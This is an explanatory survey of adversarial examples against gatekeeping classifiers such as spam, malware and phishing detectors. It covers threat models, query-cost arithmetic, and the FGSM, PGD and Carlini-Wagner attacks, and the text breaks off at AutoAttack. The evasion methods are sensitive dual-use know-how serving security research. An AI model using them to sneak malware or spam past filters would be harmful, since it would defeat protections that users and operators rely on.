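# Adversarial examples against deployed classifiers: attacks that use knowledge of the training data or the model

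## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a trained classifier gives the wrong answer, without changing what the input really is. For example, a spammer might paste a few dozen harmless words below a sales pitch so that the email gets past a filter. Someone might also shift the pixel values in a photograph of a panda too slightly for the eye to notice, but enough that an image-recognition program stops labelling it "panda". Researchers began to study such inputs around 2004, in work on spam filters, and later found them for malware detectors, image recognition and speech recognition. They are a security problem chiefly for gatekeeping classifiers, which decide whether a file, an email, a face or an upload gets through.

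### How a classifier arrives at an answer

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. One example is a filter that checks incoming email attachments. It first reduces each file to a list of numbers, called features, such as how many scripts, comments and pages the file contains. It then combines the features into a single number, the score. If the score passes a threshold, the filter blocks the file.

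The rule that turns features into a score comes from data. The filter's builders collect a training set, perhaps thousands of files already labeled "harmless" or "malicious", and choose a general form for the rule, with adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss measures how badly the scores fit the labels across the training set, and training adjusts the parameters until the loss is low. The training program usually does this by computing the gradient, which gives how fast the loss rises or falls as each parameter increases slightly. It then shifts each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

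The simplest rule is a weighted sum. Suppose, using invented numbers, that training produced a weight of +2 for each script, −0.3 for each comment and −0.1 for each page, and that the threshold is 3. A malicious file with two scripts, one comment and two pages scores 4 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 3.5, and the filter blocks it. Adding two comments lowers the score to 2.9, so the file passes, although its scripts still do the same thing.

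An attacker can calculate that change. The calculation again uses a gradient, this time of the score with respect to the input, with the parameters held fixed. The gradient has one entry per feature, which gives the rate at which the score changes as that feature changes. For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every file. A neural network stacks many such sums in layers with a nonlinear step between them, so its gradient differs from one input to the next, but a computer can calculate it just as easily.

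### What does not count

A misclassified file is an adversarial example only if someone set out to trick the filter. Every filter also lets some malicious files through and blocks some harmless ones without anybody having tricked it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, excludes these errors from the field.

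An adversarial example also requires a classifier that the attacker has not tampered with. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training set so that the classifier learns a bad rule. With an adversarial example, the attacker changes only the input, after training, which is why security researchers also call the attack "evasion". Early writers on spam used "poisoning" for both. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) distinguished attacks that get a spam message delivered from attacks that teach the filter to distrust innocent words. As an example of the second kind, he cites a 2004 experiment in which adding common English words to the spam used for training and testing cut the share of flagged messages that really were spam from 84% to 67%.

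An attack that bypasses the classifier does not use an adversarial example. Someone who logs in with a stolen password has beaten the system, but its face-recognition model made no error. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) treats the existence of such an easier route as a warning that research on adversarial examples may be missing what matters for that system's security. Copying a model by sending it many queries is also a separate kind of attack, because it breaches the model's secrecy, though the copy can help an attacker make adversarial examples.

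Definitions differ on how small the change has to be. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described small, deliberately worst-case changes to examples from the dataset, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still requires a small distance between the original and the altered input. Gilmer and colleagues prefer a broader definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as an ordinary input. For a filter that blocks files, the size of the change matters less than whether the malicious file still works.

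### The perturbation budget

To study attacks with numbers, researchers fix a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, the attacker must keep the distance d(x, x′) at or below a limit ε (epsilon). The limit means nothing until one says how to measure distance, and three measures dominate:

- the largest change to any single feature or pixel, written L∞;
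- the Euclidean length of the change, written L2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
- the number of features or pixels that changed at all, written L0.

These distance measures can disagree about which of two changes is smaller. Take a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in total), with brightness running from 0 to 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L0 distance of 784. Flipping one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on all three. The overall shift is therefore ten times smaller by L∞, which measures the largest change to any pixel, but larger by L2 and L0. A fourth measure, L1, adds up the absolute changes. Biggio and Roli (2017) write in *Wild Patterns* that limits on L2 or L∞ tend to produce a slight blur across the whole image, while a limit on L1 produces a few strongly altered pixels, like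 grains of salt and pepper.

None of these numbers measures whether the input still is what it was. Only a person can judge whether a picture still shows a panda, and the only way to find out whether a program still works is to run it. Distance is a proxy for these checks, but a large change can leave the input essentially the same, and a small one can ruin it. Shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the left changes nearly every pixel value, yet nobody would call it a different photograph. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirated boxing match, whose viewers tolerate cropping and other obvious alterations, so a tight limit on distance would describe a restriction that the pirate does not face. Conversely, one wrong byte can stop a program from running, and adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an email.

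The true label can become doubtful even within a modest budget. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, altered a handwritten "3" until a classifier classified it as a "7", with a budget of about 2.5% of the total brightness the image could hold. One version of their attack produced an image that only weakly resembled a "7". Another, which steered the image towards typical sevens, produced what looked like a mixture of the two digits, and calling that a "7" may not be much of a mistake.

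The budget is still useful because anyone can compute it and compare results under it. But it is an upper limit, and an attacker has no reason to stay far below it. Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about adversarial examples is that they must be minimally changed. A file that scores just below the detection threshold will be caught if the operator lowers the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker uses the whole budget to push the score as low as possible.

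### From spam filters to image networks

Spam filters were the first learned classifiers that large numbers of people tried to fool. Many used naive Bayes, which weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the weights. The obvious way to fool such a filter is to add innocent words, meaning words that are more common in legitimate mail. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham doubted that this would work, because the most innocent words are the names of a recipient's friends and terms from the recipient's job, which spammers can't know.

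At a conference at MIT in 2004, Graham-Cumming presented a test of the idea on POPFile, a filter of this type. When he added random words, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then included a remote image that reported back when a message had arrived, and used a second filter to learn which words had helped. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that worked. The attack was impractical, and blocking remote images defeats it, but it showed that the spammer had lacked information about which words would work.

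*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game in which the spammer has full information, including the filter's weights, and incurs a fixed penalty for each added word. The corpus came from a linguistics mailing list and held 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. With no attack, a naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, it missed all 481. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter to anticipate exactly this spammer, and it missed 93 under the same attack, assuming that each side knew the other's penalties and methods.

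Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge an unrealistic assumption and asked what a spammer could do without it. In a companion paper that year, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. Maximum entropy also adds up word weights but fits them differently. They counted how many words they had to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

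| How the attacker picks words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Average test messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | none suffice; the message looks more like spam | none suffice; the message looks more like spam | 0 |
| Common in public text, rare in spam | 112 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words that testing turns up | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
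| Best words that testing turns up | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than the other filter on ordinary mail. But it was easier to fool once the attacker could test words, because it placed very large weights on a few of them. Retraining on altered messages restored both filters' performance almost completely. But that test used words from the same lists as the attack, and Lowd and Meek say the remedy depends on the filter learning faster than spammers find new words.

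These filters were all linear, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear ones would resist attack. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and succeeded with only 0.025% of the files. Šrndić and Laskov attributed the low success rate to a transformation too complex to invert, but they had in effect designed the attack for linear classifiers. Later that year, both joined Biggio and colleagues on a paper whose attack followed the gradient of the classifier's score instead, so it didn't need to invert the transformation.

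The PDF experiment in that paper is close to the running example above. The features were counts of structural keywords, and the attacker could only add keywords, since removing them might corrupt the file. With the threshold set so that the filter wrongly blocked 0.5% of harmless files, five to ten additions were enough to get nearly every malicious file past a linear classifier. Small neural networks seemed much more robust at first, because their score was almost flat far from the threshold and the gradient there was too small to guide the attack. When Biggio and colleagues added a term to the attack that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, it worked on the networks far more often.

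Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They were studying what deep image networks learn, not how to attack them, and searched for the smallest Euclidean change that would make a network give an image a label they chose. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see, though they had expected to need a visible one. A leading network of the day classified a set of assorted photographs, altered in this way, as "ostrich". On handwritten digits, changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hard for people to read, but the classifier still got half of them right. These failures therefore differ from poor performance on degraded images, because they depend on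 changing the image in particular directions that a search reliably finds and random noise seldom does.

### What the attacker can get at

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and its parameters, so they can compute the gradient directly and test every attempt in private. Dalvi et al. and Szegedy et al. both studied this kind of attack.

In a query attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers, and sends inputs to find out which get through. Lowd and Meek proved that for linear filters with yes-or-no features, an attacker who starts with one blocked and one accepted message can find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. They also proved that the number of queries this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In their spam tests, the disguise came within 17% of the minimum more than half the time. The attack took a median of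 261,000 queries against naive Bayes with a full dictionary, and about 9,000 against maximum entropy with a list of 1,000 words.

In the remaining case, the attacker has neither the model nor its answers and knows only something about its data and design. Few attackers know less than this, since, as Biggio and Roli point out, a person who knows what a classifier is for also knows roughly what its makers trained it on. For some models, knowing the data and design exactly is enough to reconstruct the model. Lowd and Meek observe that the exact training data and configuration of a naive Bayes filter would reveal its exact weights, because the weights are ratios of counts. The same information does not fully reveal a neural network's weights, because training starts from random parameters and two runs produce different weights. The attacker can still train a stand-in model on similar data, compute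 the adversarial example there, and count on transfer, meaning that the example also works on the target model. Biggio and colleagues tried this on their PDF filters with stand-ins trained on 100 files, a fifth as many as the targets were trained on, and the attack succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge. They labelled the 100 files with the target's own answers, but using the true labels gave similar results. The stand-ins had the same features and type of model as the targets, so the attack still relied on substantial knowledge of the targets' design.

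## The threat model of a classifier that decides what gets through

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and resources. No filter is secure against every attacker, since one with enough access could edit the classifier's parameters instead of disguising an input. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore treat the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible or too easy to refute.

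### What the attacker wants and can change

Most attackers of a gatekeeping classifier want to get something through that it should block. Biggio and Roli call this an integrity violation, because the system keeps working normally for everyone else. In an availability violation, the attacker gets other people's harmless items blocked. For example, a software company might want a malware detector to block a rival's app. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, point out that the company can't do this by altering the input, because it doesn't control the rival's file. It would have to poison the detector's training data instead.

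An attacker who wants to get something through still has to preserve whatever makes it worth sending. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five cases, from the most restricted attacker to the least:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody could notice | None found |
| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A compromising photo of a particular person |
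| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguised face, with guards watching |
| Any input that carries the payload | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) found no compelling example of a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes unnoticeable. Malware authors, for instance, can choose any program that does the same damage, and they don't have to start from a particular file.

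Attackers also differ in how often they can try and what they learn from each attempt. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written by academics and staff from Meta and two security companies, describes how Facebook filters spam. The first layer looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth classifies the content, so the first three can still block an image that would fool the content classifier. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it, and the same post may lead to a ban one day and a CAPTCHA the next.

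The order of moves also matters. If the attacker settles on a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and retrain. The attacker can design inputs for a specific model if the defender has to commit to it first. In spam filtering, the two sides take turns responding to each other.

### Grading what the attacker knows

Researchers often describe an attacker's knowledge as "white-box" (everything), "black-box" (nothing) or "gray-box" (something in between). Apruzzese and colleagues found that these labels mean different things in different papers. For example, one paper uses "white-box" for an attacker who knows the model but not the training data, while another calls much the same attacker "gray-box". Biggio and Roli instead list what an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker may also know about any defences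 around the model, such as a check on incoming files.

Suciu and colleagues turned such a list into a scheme called FAIL, after its four dimensions:

- **Features:** which features the attacker knows about.
- **Algorithm:** which learning algorithm the attacker uses to imitate the target model, which may not be the one its builders used.
- **Instances:** which labelled training examples the attacker has.
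- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

Knowing about a feature and being able to change it are separate advantages. The attachment filter from the earlier example blocks any file scoring above 3. The malicious file scored 3.5, and two added comments brought it down to 2.9. If the filter also adds 0.5 when the sender is unknown, an attacker who doesn't know this computes 2.9 and sends the file, but its real score is 3.4 and the filter blocks it. An attacker who knows about the feature but can't change it adds four comments instead of two, and the file passes at 2.8.

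According to Suciu and colleagues, commercial malware detectors often mix known and secret features. The type of model may be public while the training data is private, and the features may include both a program's system calls, which anyone can observe, and an undisclosed reputation score. Security companies tend to keep their features secret rather than their algorithms, but earlier tests of whether attacks transfer between models had mostly varied the algorithm. An existing evasion attack became less effective when the attacker knew less about factors other than the algorithm, such as the features or training data.

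A second scheme comes from Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (the title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey). They sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers in which the attacker can't see the model's parameters. Their four dimensions are:

- whether the attacker can query the target model before submitting the final input;
- what each answer reveals, which may be only the chosen label, scores for the top few labels, or scores for all of them;
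- how far the attacker's own data overlaps in kind with the target's training data (not at all, partly or completely);
- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

These choices give 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for half of them. Only one attack was designed for an attacker who sees the top few scores, although commercial services commonly return these. None was designed for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, which Suya and colleagues consider perhaps the most realistic case. Researchers studying attacks without queries have most often assumed that the attacker's data, or the data used to train a model the attacker downloaded, closely matches the target's. Published success rates may therefore overstate how often a typical outsider would succeed.

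The two schemes suit different classifiers. An image classifier's features are pixels, which the attacker knows and can usually change, so Suya and colleagues don't need separate dimensions for features and leverage. Those two dimensions may matter most for a malware detector. FAIL treats the number of queries only as a limit on the attacker's budget. Another scheme, *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), grades how closely the attacker's data source, model architecture and class balance match the target's.

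### How the knowledge gets out

Some training data is public. Suciu and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. It can learn from public records, which an attacker can also download. A company that trains on a public dataset and its own private examples also exposes part of its training data. Malware detectors are harder to copy because their training samples may be private or scarce.

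An attacker can benefit from training data without seeing it by using a pretrained model. Many developers start from a published network and adjust it to their own task, and an attacker can download the same network. Even a different public model helps if its makers trained it on similar data. Suya and colleagues caution that good public models are common for images but may not exist for other tasks, especially in security.

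Companies also describe their systems in patents, which have to explain how an invention works, and in talks by their engineers. At a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues showed Facebook's four layers, but not the features or parameters. Developer documentation can be more specific. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tests AI systems that moderate content by answering a fixed question about it. Its default attacker knows the wording of the question because a public developer guide contains it.

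Attackers can learn the most about a classifier when it runs on a customer's own device. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of mobile apps, which found that 41% of those using machine learning did not protect their models. Encrypted hardware can hide the parameters, but the device's owner may still be able to query the model without limit. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) notes that partial knowledge from reverse engineering or leaks has been enough to beat commercial products. It considers four attackers of a layered detector. The first knows none of the components, the second knows the signatures (fixed patterns that identify known malware), the third knows the model that examines files without running them, and the fourth knows both the signatures and that model. Even the fourth doesn't know the detector's thresholds and has to guess them by finding the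 score that would wrongly flag 1% of files in a separate collection.

### The arithmetic of attempts and false alarms

An attacker who can retry needs only one success. If each attempt passes with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.02 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87. A filter that stops 98% of malicious files will therefore probably let at least one through if an attacker sends a hundred. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "test set attack" for submitting ordinary inputs, with no alterations designed to fool the classifier, until it makes a mistake. This attack threatens any classifier whose error rate isn't zero.

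Real attempts are seldom independent. If the hundred files are near-copies that the filter scores alike, they pass or fail together, and the chance of success is still 0.02. If they fall into ten groups of ten near-copies, the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18. An attacker can raise it by varying the attempts more. Learning from the filter's answers helps even more, because each attempt can then be more likely to succeed than the one before.

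Detecting failed attempts helps the defender, who can close the attacker's account. Suppose each blocked file has a one-in-ten chance of getting the sender's account closed. On any attempt, the file passes with probability 0.02, and the account closes with probability 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098. The chance that a file passes before the account closes is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.098), or about 0.17, even if the attacker plans unlimited attempts. An attacker who keeps trying until a file passes therefore needs about six accounts on average, and the cost of the attack includes the price of those accounts.

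Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, express this as a formula:

cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged)

Sending queries can be very easy, since Facebook users could upload 1,000 images at once to an album. But a flagged query may get the attacker's account suspended. Earlier researchers had counted only the total number of queries, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that at least half the queries in the attacks they tested would have been flagged. The most efficient attack needed a median of 328 queries per image, of which 244 were flagged. If each flagged query led to a suspension, the attacker would lose 244 accounts on one image.

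They then redesigned several attacks to approach the classifier's boundary from the permitted side, which cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. But one version sent 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries, which makes sense only if a flagged query is roughly a thousand times worse for the attacker than an unflagged one. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) has since introduced attacks that balance the two kinds of query according to how much worse a flagged one is.

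Making the filter stricter also blocks more legitimate items. A filter that sees 10 million legitimate items a day and wrongly blocks 0.1% of them blocks 10,000. If 10,000 malicious items also arrive and the filter stops 98% of them, or 9,800, more than half of everything it blocks is harmless. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold until only 1% of malicious items pass, and this doubles the false alarms. The filter then blocks another 10,000 legitimate items a day, yet an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts still has a 0.63 probability of getting at least one through. Reducing that to 0.05 would require a pass rate of about 1 in 2,000. The operator also has to weigh the two errors differently, since losing an important email usually does more harm than receiving one more advertisement.

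### The charge that research threat models are unrealistic

Gilmer and colleagues objected that most research on defences had little to do with such attackers. More than fifty recent papers assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a small perturbation budget. The usual motivating examples did not fit this assumption. Many papers imagined someone subtly altering a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, but an attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

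They also argued that a defence can help attackers. Many of the defences they reviewed increased the number of errors on ordinary inputs, which makes it easier to succeed by trying inputs until one passes. If the share of malicious files that pass unaltered rose from 2% to 5%, the chance of getting at least one file through in ten independent attempts would rise from 18% to 40%.

To test the limits on what an attacker may change, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the leading defence for handwritten digits, which was designed to resist changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel's brightness. They left the digit alone and changed the background without limit. The digits stayed legible, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing random lines across the image also caused misclassifications, requiring a median of six queries and no knowledge of the model.

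Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed about how to count errors. He argued that security depends less on how many inputs a classifier gets wrong than on whether an attacker can find those inputs easily, reuse them, and use them against other models. How much accuracy on ordinary inputs to give up for robustness then depends on how often attackers appear. In one published comparison, a more robust image model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

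Apruzzese and colleagues studied what real attackers do. They obtained records from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's site to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers reviewed about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks were simple, and none seemed to need a gradient. Of the 100 pages, 23 had a blurred logo, 20 used cropping, and 16 left out the company's name.

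This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses more sophisticated ones. The sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about, and a well-computed adversarial example would be designed to make it confidently wrong. The researchers say they can't be certain how anyone made the pages, and at the 2023 conference their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their observation that there is no concrete evidence of gradients in real attacks on network intrusion detectors, but adds no new search for any.

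In a 2021 contest, entrants had to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. By the usual measure, the number of queries, the first team's attack was the most efficient. But that team's two members took until the last day of the 42-day contest, partly because they were waiting to see how others did, while the team with 608 queries was one person who finished on day 12. The team with 9,982 queries had probably automated most of the work. Query counts leave out labour and expertise, which may be what criminals have least of. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, similarly said that computing an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark.

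### What a worst-case test can still show

An attacker doesn't need gradients to find an adversarial example. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever works best. The phishing pages with blurred logos count as adversarial examples too. Researchers use gradients because they are an efficient way to find a classifier's weak points, whether or not a particular criminal would use them.

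Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but someone deliberately searching for it may find it. They also argue that a defender shouldn't count on secrecy, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A classifier that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one who knows less, provided that both are allowed the same changes, but withstanding the less informed attacker doesn't guarantee that it will withstand one with full knowledge.

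A test gives the defender an upper limit on the damage only if it finds the worst case. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that a fixed attack is informative only to the extent that it would find adversarial examples if they existed. In the same year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reported getting around seven of nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, after standard gradient methods had failed against them.

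The limit also applies only to the changes the test allowed. A test that gives the attacker full knowledge of the digit classifier but caps changes at 0.3 per pixel doesn't measure what an attacker could do by repainting the background. Carlini and colleagues accept that small-change rules don't match real threats well, but they think a model that fails under those rules will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. Passing such a test is therefore much weaker evidence of security than failing it is of vulnerability. For a malware detector, a worst-case test would have to give the attacker full knowledge and allow any change that leaves the malware working.

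Operators still have to decide which weaknesses to fix first. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, but argue that a company should weigh the likelihood and damage of an attack against the cost of preventing it. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates part of this judgement. The system's owner answers questions about the system and one kind of attacker, such as an employee or a customer, and the program ranks possible attacks by feasibility, likely success and impact. But it takes its success rates from published experiments, so it has the same gaps they do. For example, few experiments cover attackers whose data only partly resembles the target's.

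## How the input is computed when the attacker has the model

A white-box attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

where L is the loss, θ (theta) the parameters, x the original input, y its true label and δ (delta) the change. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example all those that shift no pixel by more than ε. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t minimises L(θ, x + δ, t) instead. Someone hiding from a face-recognition watchlist can use the first version, since any wrong name will do. Someone unlocking another person's phone needs the second.

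The attacker wants to change the label, but searches for an input with a high loss because the loss changes gradually and has a gradient to follow. The label stays the same until the input crosses a decision boundary, so it gives the search no direction.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose a filter computes a weighted sum of 10,000 input values, where every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and blocks any input that scores above 0. One input scores +3, and the attacker may change each of its values by up to 0.05.

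Within this budget, the attacker lowers the score most by subtracting 0.05 from every value with a positive weight and adding 0.05 to every value with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. All 10,000 together lower it by 5, to −2, so the input passes. A shift of 0.03 per value would have been enough.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it. The typical net effect is 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05, a hundredth of the effect of the deliberate change. To move the score by 3, random changes would typically have to shift each value by 3 instead of 0.03, and half the time the score would move the wrong way.

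Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, changing each of n input values by ε can move the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. The L∞ distance stays ε however large n is, so the attacker can move the score further when the input has more values. With 100 values instead of 10,000, the budget above would move the score by only 0.05. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values.

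They argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. They also found that training with random noise barely helps. A network trained on handwritten digits with random noise of the full budget misclassified 86.2% of their adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

Researchers disagree about how well the linear picture fits real networks. Many networks divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different regions, and that the attack's direction crosses more boundaries than a random direction does. It concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in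 *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tracked the target label's score along the straight line from the original image to the adversarial one and found it close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since a path made of many short straight pieces can still be nearly straight. The weighted sum therefore seems to be a good guide to why small changes add up, though not an exact description of a network.

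### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method applies the linear calculation directly to a network:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Every input value therefore moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This takes one gradient calculation.

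For a linear classifier with two classes, the method finds the worst possible change under an L∞ limit. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s, and with ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a neural network it is only an approximation, because the gradient may change a short distance from the original image. It still often works when any wrong label will do, but seldom when the attacker wants a specific one. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on a large photograph classifier, it produced a randomly chosen target label for only 2% of images, even with no limit on ε. A version that took many small steps succeeded for 99%.

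Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual form of that many-step attack:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here xᵗ is the input after t steps, α (alpha) is the size of a step, and Π is the projection, which moves the result to the nearest point inside the budget. The attack recalculates the gradient at each step. For example, with a budget of 0.03 and steps of 0.01, three upward steps raise a pixel's brightness from 0.50 to 0.53. A fourth would make it 0.54, so the projection puts it back to 0.53. If the gradient has then changed sign, the next step lowers the pixel to 0.52, a correction that the one-step method can't make. Under an L2 limit, the projection instead shrinks the whole change until its length is ε.

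Projecting at every step can make the attack succeed more often than projecting only at the end. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited the total change to an image and capped the change to any single value. Enforcing the cap during the search raised the success rate by up to 88 percentage points compared with clipping the finished image. Clipping discards part of the change, whereas a search that respects the cap from the start can make that change elsewhere in the image.

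The loss of a neural network has many peaks, and a search that climbs may stop at a low one. PGD therefore usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and a careful tester runs it several times. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at widely separated points but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

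They also ran attacks of increasing strength on one classifier of small photographs, which they had trained to resist such attacks. With changes to each pixel limited to 8 brightness levels out of 255, its accuracy fell from 87.3% on unaltered images to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on the classifier's true robustness, because a better search may find adversarial examples that the last one missed.

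### The smallest change that works

PGD looks for the most damaging change within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the size of the change, f measures how far the model is from answering t, and c sets the balance between them. The value of f is either the highest score among the other labels minus the score of t, or −κ (kappa), whichever is larger. The scores are the network's raw outputs, called logits, before it converts them into probabilities. If "cat" scores 5, "dog" scores 3 and the target is "dog", f is 2. With κ = 0, f reaches its minimum when "dog" ties with "cat". With κ = 4, f doesn't reach its minimum until "dog" leads by 4, so the search favors inputs that give the attacker a safety margin.

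The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to fooling the classifier relative to keeping the change small. If c is too small, the search leaves the image unchanged, and if it is too large, the size of the change has little effect on the search. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each. They round the result to valid brightness levels before counting a success, since rounding can erase a tiny change.

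They tried seven versions of f. The best produced changes about a third the size of those produced by the worst, which was the standard training loss that earlier attacks had used. When a network assigns nearly all the probability to one class, a small change to the input barely affects the probabilities, so the gradient near the original image is close to zero. A value of c large enough to move the search away from that image is then far too large once the gradient grows.

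The same weakness had made one defence look much stronger than it was. Defensive distillation trains a second network to reproduce the probabilities of a first, and its designers had reported that it cut attackers' success from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it raised the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482. The probabilities then came so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to exactly zero, which left earlier attacks with no direction to follow. Their new attack, which works from logits, still found an adversarial example for every image they tried.

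On undefended networks, too, the attack's changes were two to ten times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks under L0 and L2, though the L2 version was typically 10 to 100 times slower. Finding the smallest change is mainly useful for measuring how close a model is to failing, while an attacker who has only one chance to fool the model benefits more from the safety margin.

### AutoAttack

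By 2020, researchers were testing most new defences with PGD, and the results depended heavily on how they set it up. A defence's designers could choose a poor step size or a loss with vanishing gradients and report high robustness in good faith. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a test that leaves nothing to adjust. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

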